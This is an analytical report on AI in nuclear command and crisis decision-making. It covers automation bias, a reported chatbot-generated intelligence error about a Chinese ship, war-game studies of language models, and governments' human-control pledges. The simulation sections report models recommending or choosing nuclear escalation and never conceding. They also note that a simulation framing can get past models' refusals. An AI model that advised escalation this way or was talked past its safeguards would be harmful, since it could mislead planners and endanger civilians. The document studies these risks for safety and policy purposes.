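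Experts do this too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

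In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after seeing advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

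These results fit what CNN's sources thought was going wrong. Several said young analysts, who are used to AI tools, are especially likely to trust them without enough questioning, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. The Indian Express adds that some officials described pressure to publish faster, and that one source knew of similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. But none of the experiments used intelligence analysts, and nobody has published how often the agencies' reports were wrong before they had chatbots.

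Automation bias can explain the analyst's mistake better than the commanders'. If the commanders didn't know that AI had produced the finding, they were trusting a colleague and the report's format, so training them to be sceptical of computers wouldn't have helped much. It might have helped to require every AI-assisted report to disclose the use of AI and list the original intelligence behind each claim. According to CNN, the government has no single standard for checking information that AI generates. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes another source who complained of having "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

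### The case for AI in warning

Supporters of military AI can argue that the safeguards worked, since a person checked the report and nobody boarded the ship. They can also argue that people make terrible mistakes when they ignore good machines. In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the aircraft was diving towards them, but the ship's computer had recorded it climbing, so more trust in the computer might have saved the people on the airliner.

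AI might also give governments more time. Fortune reports that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty (Fortune, 2024). Four months would be enough to send weapons, warn the attacker or try to negotiate. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, presented a report on AI and this kind of long-range warning to journalists in April 2025 (Defense Writers Group, 2025).

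One correct forecast is weak evidence of how good the system is. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives events an 80 per cent chance should be wrong about one time in five, so a buyer needs to see Rhombus's other predictions, including any of wars that never happened. American intelligence agencies also saw the invasion coming in the autumn of 2021, and convincing other governments was harder.

In missile warning, where leaders have only minutes to decide, AI could help most by reducing false alarms. A system that compared satellite images with cloud cover and the position of the sun might have dismissed the false launch warnings of 1983 before Petrov had to decide. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) examined such uses for the State Department, which wanted to know about the possible security benefits as well as the risks.

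The software is hard to train or test because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. Engineers can teach it to recognise known false alarms, but a dangerous one is likely to be new, like the reflections in 1983. The software would be safest as a check on existing sensors, with people able to see when the two disagree. If a government used it to replace a sensor or an officer, it could lose the independent checks that made the earlier alarms survivable.

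Saving time on analysis helps only if leaders use that time to check the warning. If software cuts the analysis from ten minutes to four, a president gets six more minutes to think. But a commander who worries about losing missiles on the ground may want to launch sooner instead.

### What an incident channel could have done

Two days after CNN's story, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), in which Chinese analysts used the episode to argue for joint work on AI safety. Later that week, Washington and Beijing announced their planned channel for AI incidents.

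Such a channel would not have revealed the error. The Americans thought they had good intelligence about a ship, so they had no reason to report an AI incident. Asking Beijing about the cargo would have told them very little, because China would have denied that it was nuclear whether or not it was. The question might also have exposed the American intercepts, and a guilty crew could have thrown the evidence overboard.

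The United States and China had a very similar problem in 1993, without AI. American officials were convinced that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China truthfully denied it, but the Americans didn't believe the denial, and US forces followed the ship for weeks. Saudi and Chinese inspectors then searched it at the Saudi port of Dammam, with American advisers present. They found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise.

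The search worked where the denial had failed because the Americans could see the result for themselves. Consent can also help when the intelligence is right. In October 2003, a German shipping company agreed to divert its vessel *BBC China* to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Supporters of force can reasonably reply that consent can't always be obtained, and that letting real bomb parts through to avoid offending China could be a worse mistake than boarding a harmless ship.

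A channel would therefore have been most useful in 2026 for arranging an inspection in port, if there was time and someone in Beijing answered. After a mistaken boarding, Washington could also have used it to explain quickly that it wasn't starting a wider operation against Chinese shipping. Chinese officials might have suspected that blaming a chatbot was an excuse. To convince them, the Americans would have had to share details of how the report was written, including some of the secret intelligence behind it.

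## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The analyst who misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo had asked a chatbot for a fact, but a planner might also ask one what to do in a crisis. Several researchers have tested what language models recommend when nuclear weapons are an option. The best-known test, Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), led to headlines about models using nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises.

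### Payne's tournament

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

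Seven scenarios put the two countries in conflict: a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals, a Berlin-style standoff, a feared first strike, a plot to overthrow the government, and two in which a rising power challenges a declining one.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced a move and chose its actual one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight options were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The last ten were nuclear, from a hint that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to the destruction of the enemy's capital.

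The side that chose the more aggressive option gained territory, and the bigger the gap between the two sides' choices, the more it gained. A side with a large enough lead won outright. Otherwise, the side ahead when time ran out won.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, although losing models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest option any model chose was the return to starting positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or about 7 per cent.

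| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached threats against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

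### What the 95 per cent counts

The 95 per cent figure means that in 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* calls this "tactical nuclear use", and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports at least one detonation in each of the 20 games.

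That figure may be slightly too high, because two of the options above tactical use are only threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Probably between 17 and 20 games therefore included a nuclear explosion.

A more serious mistake is to read the figure as a share of decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". The two sides made 658 choices in total. Payne lists 28 choices of tactical nuclear use or higher that were followed by another turn, and the final turns of the games could add at most 42. The share was therefore between 4 and 11 per cent. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, gives a similar ceiling of 11 per cent for any one model, based on one of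 Payne's charts.

The lower figure can still mean nuclear use in many games, because an average game had about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of being nuclear, 96 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear choice. At 2 per cent per choice, 47 per cent would. A model that rarely recommends nuclear use can still be dangerous in a long crisis if somebody keeps asking it and following its advice.

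### Deadlines and accidents

Nine games had no deadline, although they stopped after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models knew there was a limit of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's behaviour differed the most between the two sets. Without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and usually won.

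Payne suspects that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 to avoid harmful answers, and that this restraint held only until it meant certain defeat. That is plausible, but the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, losing meant the country's leaders would be imprisoned or executed. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. Running the same scenario with and without a time limit would separate the two.

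The game also had an accident rule. Whenever a model chose any nuclear option, even a hint, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the software would replace its choice with one up to three steps more severe. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose it deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* reasonably objects to counting the accidents as evidence of what GPT-5.2 was willing to do.

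A model that had an accident learned about it privately and could tell its opponent in a public statement. The instructions prompted it to consider doing so, but no model did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. This is an odd result for anyone who hopes that better communication will prevent escalation, because the models had a way to clear up a mistake and did not use it. President Johnson used the hotline for almost exactly that purpose in 1967.

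When one side made a move at the level of tactical nuclear use or higher, its opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases. The players had no population to lose, so this is very weak evidence of how governments would respond, and it gives critics of maximal lethality little support.

### Older models and human experts

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues got a similar result from older models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had five models each run eight invented countries for fourteen simulated days. The models included Meta's Llama-2 Chat and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a war. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began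 with nothing unusual.

According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first from all three starting points, and none had de-escalated by the end. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarise the same study more mildly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, writing that most of the models escalated and that arms races rarely ended in nuclear use. The escalation from a neutral start is the most interesting result, because an alarming scenario can't explain it.

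*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with people, which neither Rivera nor Payne did. It gave models and 214 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. Payne describes the models as "significantly more aggressive", a stronger claim than Jensen and colleagues make in their summary. They also point out that the game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts would have been slower than models to use nuclear weapons.

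### Tests on newer models

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models for advice instead of having them play a game. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, and answered each version five times. In the 76 crisis scenarios, each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of each model's answers.

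GPT-5.2 was tested in both this study and Payne's, so newer models alone don't explain the difference in results. Unlike a single question, a game gives a model many chances to escalate, and the opponent's moves can make the situation worse each turn.

The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked a crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. For 24 per cent of the questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asked only once would not see this variation. The advice depended on which country the model was advising. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

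In 25 of the scenarios, the models chose whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM and Gemini declined about 70 per cent of the time, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated slightly more often than not. When the researchers repeated a small sample of these questions and let the models write their own answers, the models rejected both options in 14 of 24 responses and proposed cooperating on conditions. Some of the apparent hostility to arms control may therefore have come from the lack of a conditional option, and real agreements nearly always have conditions.

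In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) used a much starker test. A model advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. Launching always led to victory. In one version, the country was certain to win even without launching. GPT-5.2 and three other models still recommended a launch in 87 to 100 per cent of these runs, depending on the model and the language, while Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended one.

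Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the unnecessary launch in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction to write out the reasoning in a particular language. With an English prompt, the model recommended the launch in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English, more than double the rate without the instruction, and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Each percentage comes from only 30 runs, but these differences are too large to be chance.

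Users can also write instructions that reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* added two simple, non-technical changes to the design that Rivera and colleagues had used, and escalation fell substantially. An army that buys such a model can therefore make its advice less escalatory, provided that someone tests the model.

### How much comes from the game

Payne's scenarios strongly encourage escalation. In the one about a feared first strike, Payne told the models that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in this scenario. But the prompts did not fully determine how the models behaved. Claude began the same scenario by pulling its forces back, because it judged the intelligence unreliable, and eventually won. When GPT-5.2 played itself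 in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns.

The scoring is a bigger problem because one side's gain was always the other's loss, unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to which Payne compares his game. Two restrained players would have kept more of their forces than two aggressive ones, but they would have earned no points for avoiding a war. The tournament therefore can't show whether models would cooperate when cooperation would benefit both sides.

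Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had tested earlier models in actual prisoner's dilemmas, across nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models cooperated so consistently that hostile opponents exploited them, while Gemini exploited opponents who cooperated. Changing the payoffs can therefore produce a great deal of cooperation from some models, but not all.

The models also had good reason to treat the tournament as a game. Before one nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 described territory in its reasoning as "the only victory metric". Touchent presented his test as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch. The game framing weakens predictions of what the models would do with real weapons, but it matters less for advice, because military staffs routinely plan through exercises and hypothetical cases. An officer who wanted help with a nuclear plan could describe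 it as a simulation, truthfully or not, and probably get an answer.

Training text may explain some of the aggression. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been published on how to stop a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. Touchent's results are consistent with this explanation, because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons discusses the victims more. But he couldn't inspect the training data, and nobody has shown that it caused the difference.

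If Panda and Reddie are right, the models' advice has a bias planners should know about. They also warn that games between models provide data about models, not people. Payne's results are therefore poor evidence about whether human leaders would escalate, or whether deterrence would work on them.

### Leaders, staff and Singer's objection

No government is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, thinks none will. He argues in AI Frontiers that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, or to follow a machine's advice against their own view. He adds that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power, and cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved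 nuclear decisions.

Singer still believes AI is making nuclear war more likely, through what it does to people. Governments that fear falling permanently behind in AI will race and feel less secure. Fake images, faulty analysis and overconfidence in new weapons will lead them to misjudge each other. AI also helps to guide hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre around radar, which he says could cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. He would rather limit those weapons than campaign against machines that launch missiles. (Satellites could still see such a weapon being launched, so the time lost depends on whether leaders would wait for radar to confirm the warning.)

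He is probably right about presidents, but they choose among options prepared by people who are busier, more junior and more likely to use a chatbot. In the Chinese ship case, the commanders apparently didn't know that AI had contributed to the report. A leader who would never take a machine's advice could likewise receive it without knowing it, as three options in a staff paper. Jensen and colleagues worry about this kind of influence too.

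### Would the advice make planners more forceful?

Suppose planners working alone would choose force in a share h of cases, an AI adviser recommends force in a share a, and planners adopt its recommendation instead of their own judgment with probability w. They will then choose force in a share (1 − w)h + wa of cases, so the advice changes the share by w(a − h).

If planners would use force in 20 per cent of cases on their own, the adviser recommends it in 40 per cent, and planners give the adviser's view a weight of 0.3, their use of force rises by 6 percentage points. If the adviser recommends force in only 10 per cent of cases, their use of force falls by 3 points. So an aggressive-sounding adviser makes planners more forceful only if it is more aggressive than they are and they give its advice some weight.

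The studies so far mostly measure how often models recommend escalation, which depends heavily on the model, the wording of the prompt and even its language. Lamparth and colleagues provide some evidence that models can recommend escalation more often than human experts in a conventional crisis. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of cases, but they had no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show whether experts would do so more or less often. None of these experiments gave the models' advice to a human planner, so none measured how much it would influence a planner's decisions.

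NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game in which human players from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI. It found that AI could keep up pressure on human decision-makers. But people probably treat an AI opponent's moves differently from an AI assistant's suggestions.

There is good reason to suspect that some models would push planners towards force, especially if the planners were short of time and used the model with its default settings. The evidence doesn't establish this, and a carefully prompted model might push them away from force.

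An experiment could test this fairly directly. It would randomly assign experienced officers to four groups, all working through the same crises. One group would have no adviser, another would have an ordinary commercial model, and a third would have the same model instructed to always include a conditional agreement among the options. The fourth would read the commercial model's advice but believe that a human colleague had written it, which would show whether the source of the advice matters. Everyone would record a choice before and after seeing any advice, and half the crises would have a tight deadline.

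The scenarios would also need hidden facts that the researchers reveal only afterwards. In some scenarios the rival would be about to attack, and force would be the right response. In others it would only be preparing to defend itself. Without both kinds, every forceful choice would count as a mistake, and no supporter of military superiority should accept such a test.

The experiment would need about 290 independent decisions per group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the use of force from 20 to 30 per cent. Asking each officer to judge several crises would reduce the number of officers needed, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If officers with the commercial model chose force more often than those without an adviser when the rival was only defending itself, but no more often when the rival was about to attack, the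 advice would have biased them towards force.

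## Agreements on AI and nuclear weapons since 2024

Governments have made promises about AI and nuclear weapons, but most are only a sentence or two long and none is a treaty.

| Date | Who | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | About 60 countries, in Seoul | Human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions | Voluntary document |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A sentence in the accounts of a meeting |
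| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | A call for nuclear powers to publish policies on human control | Recommendation |
| February 2026 | 35 countries, in A Coruña | Principles for military AI | Voluntary document |
| September 2026 | United States and China | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Summit announcement |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in major military actions | Spoken report by an American official |

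### What the promises cover

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

Britain, France and the United States had made a broader commitment in August 2022, to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. "Informing" seems to include warning and analysis, so a president who ordered a launch after reading a false warning written by AI might have broken the 2022 commitment while still keeping the 2024 one.

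The Trump administration repeated the broader version in May 2026, so the policy has continued through a change of government. Russia said the same month that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear field, but did not specify in which decisions. China wrote in 2025 that people must bear ultimate responsibility and keep control of the relevant weapons. India and Pakistan have made similar statements, leaving Israel and North Korea as the only nuclear-armed states that have not.

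None of these statements would stop a later leader from changing the policy. The US Congress put a version into the defence law for fiscal year 2025, which says that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A future Congress would have to vote to remove that provision, but it covers only the last step, after the president has decided.

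### The United Nations vote

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In its main paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear powers that haven't done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control. It adds that their systems should "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

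The nine countries that voted against were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear power voted in favour (RSIS, 2026).

Four of the opponents had already announced policies of human control, so their votes look strange. The word "operationalizing" may partly explain them, since operationalizing human control would mean turning a slogan into procedures and publishing them. In December 2024, Russia had also objected to phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, saying they have no clear legal definition. The United States told the Security Council in September 2026 that it rejects global governance of AI. These positions make the votes easier to understand, but they don't prove what decided them. Japan, which abstained, said it was weighing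 AI's opportunities against its risks, according to TRANSCEND's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

The text also begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. This statement probably wasn't the main obstacle, since the five official nuclear powers accepted the same idea at treaty conferences in 2000 and 2010.

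A second resolution, on military AI in general, passed in committee by 166 votes to 5. The United States and Russia opposed that one too, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia later proposed its own AI resolution, which a UN committee approved in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57. That resolution excludes military uses, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* from the Russian technology news site CNews (2026), so it does not apply to nuclear command.

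### The summits and the failed treaty conference

Governments have also discussed military AI at summits in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Countries including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Seoul document, which repeated the broad promise of 2022. China did not endorse it. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

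The United States started a separate voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023. According to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), the first draft contained a sentence about nuclear weapons that the published version omits. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, thinks the summits have done important work but cover too many subjects to deal with nuclear command properly.

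The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years. Their May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Kimball blames the treaty's five nuclear powers, which had every passage removed that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The members still did not agree on the last draft, which noted only that dialogue among the five powers "could facilitate future arms control discussions".

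The American delegation said it had proposed talks among the five countries on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, and it pointed to China's build-up. Kimball considers the offer too vague for countries with such different forces.

The American and Russian pledges of May 2026 come from national reports to this same conference. So each government was willing to describe its own policy on human control, even though the conference couldn't agree on any common text. Separate national statements are easier to produce than an agreement because no government has to accept another's wording, but they are less useful to a rival who wants to know what the words mean.

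### Has the new channel been used?

In September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that their teams discussed AI there during trade talks. A few days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, and a channel for incidents. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.)

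Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government said which incidents would count or what a notification would contain. War on the Rocks classifies both arrangements as confidence-building measures because they do not limit any weapons or include verification.

The channel was still unfinished on 10 November. Bessent said in a speech that day that the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that he said work on the dialogue had begun and the countries "are establishing" the channel. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports that the Americans hoped to build the channel with China.

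Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which could loosely be counted as the promised exchange. There is no public sign that officials met separately by the end of the month or that anyone has used the channel. It may exist only on paper, or it may have been set up, but nobody can know whether it works until one side sends a warning and the other answers.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

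The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not "be autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

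VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as wanting the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, 2026), but the quoted sentence isn't specifically about the military. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and the White House did not answer a request for details (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

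If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding covers more than the 2024 one because it includes conventional war. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and nobody has defined "major". An officer who approved hundreds of targets a day from a list compiled by software would be involved. A commander could personally launch an operation and then let drones choose their own targets for the rest of the week. Both governments could probably keep this promise without changing their current plans, including those for the American Autonomous Warfare Command.

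### What human control could require

Military planners usually distinguish between a person *in the loop*, who must select and authorise each target before a weapon fires, and a person *on the loop*, who can stop an automatic action but doesn't have to approve it. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that in nuclear command, people in the loop have also checked the information from warning systems and dealt with technical faults.

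*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) found that the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty all emphasise human oversight and see value in AI for warning and decision support, but that it's unclear how far they agree on what human oversight means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) raises the same problem with the term "meaningful human control".

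A usable definition would have to cover each stage at which software could influence the outcome.

| Stage | What software might do | What a person would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Combine sensor data into a report of an attack | Check at least one sensor directly |
| Options | Rank targets and responses | Add or remove options, including waiting |
| Decision | Recommend a response | Decide, with real freedom to refuse |
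| Execution | Send orders to the forces | Confirm that the order is genuine |

The person also needs time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detecting and checking it takes 5, and reaching the president takes another 5. Land-based missiles need their orders 10 minutes before impact to escape destruction, which leaves 10 minutes for the decision. If the missile comes from a submarine and takes only 15 minutes, the deadline for those orders passes before anyone reaches the president. A promise that a person will decide then means very little unless the country is willing to absorb the attack and retaliate later. Secure submarines make later retaliation possible, so they do more for human control than any rule about software could.

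The protection a human in the loop provides also depends on how well that person checks the software's advice. If software gives bad advice once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches 46 per cent of the errors, like the most experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 54 errors in every 100,000 cases still get through. If the reviewer instead studied separate evidence before seeing the advice and caught 95 per cent, only 5 would get through, less than a tenth as many.

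Governments could measure whether human checks work by planting false reports in exercises and counting how often officers reject them. If the officers approve nearly all of them, the check is a formality. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) reports that experts at a 2025 meeting knew of no process or metrics for judging new uses of AI in nuclear command. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that exercises are crucial but insufficient, since no simulation captures the entire command system in a real crisis.

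### Sisson's and Jiang's red lines

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals, described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Both take part in an unofficial American–Chinese dialogue that has met since 2019.

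Sisson proposes that only people be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. An AI system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim would struggle to tell an accidental attack from an ordered one. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two governments can't use the phrase for different amounts of autonomy.

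These rules address a more likely danger than a computer launching missiles. Both countries probably already have software that looks for weaknesses in each other's networks, and their leaders have much less reason to control that work themselves than to control missile launches.

A rule against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems works only if the attacker can recognise those systems. Kimball warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack a network to disrupt American aircraft without knowing that it also carried nuclear orders. For the rule to work, the United States would have to separate the systems or tell China which ones are off limits, but telling China would also give it a list of targets. Spying could also be mistaken for an attack, because a program that has broken into a command network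 to copy data may look exactly like one that is about to disable it.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive software could respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack. The first country could call to explain that the operation was accidental or still under investigation, but a deliberate attacker would say the same. The explanation would be more convincing if the caller also stopped the operation and helped repair the damage. Beijing has a poor record of answering the existing military hotlines in a crisis.

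### Firebreaks

Kimball thinks the human-in-the-loop principle is necessary but insufficient. He wants nuclear powers to build automatic *firebreaks* into their command systems to block any step towards nuclear use that a person hadn't approved. In his clearest example, software that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to the system that carries launch orders, so an officer would have to read the result and pass it on.

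A physical gap of this kind protects well against software that acts by itself and against a hacker who gets into the warning network, but a person can still believe a false warning and pass it on. In 1979 and 1980, American crews prepared for war because people believed false warnings on a screen. Kimball's second firebreak would partly address this by barring AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from producing new target lists for a president during a nuclear war.

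*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes independent audits and regular reports from military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations. Some of its other proposals would change nuclear strategy itself, such as giving up plans for prompt retaliation and declaring that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack. Kimball wants states to stop relying on nuclear deterrence altogether. Someone who believes deterrence keeps the peace can reject that part and still want warning software disconnected from launch systems.

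The ban on AI targeting is harder to defend. Admiral Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to Strategic Command's mission because it helps to interpret large amounts of data. A defender of AI targeting could add that better analysis might find a smaller strike that kills fewer civilians, or show a president that a proposed strike would fail. Kimball would answer that people under pressure may choose from the options the computer lists and forget that the list is incomplete. There is little evidence from nuclear planning for either claim, and the experiments with language models suggest that models differ widely.

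### Why software is hard to check

Inspectors can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't use one to check whether a program waits for human approval. An engineer might be able to remove that requirement in minutes by changing one setting. If inspectors examined a system once a year and its owner updated it every month, the inspectors would know the current version for about one month in twelve. The American military now wants new AI models within 30 days of their public release, so monthly updates are plausible.

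Governments also can't ban the software outright, because the same model may both summarise office documents and rank targets. Inspectors would have to check how the military uses it. But inspectors who could read the code of a nuclear command system well enough to rule out a hidden function might also learn how to attack the system. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's problem of transparency and security. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons in laboratories that looked civilian, which is a discouraging precedent.

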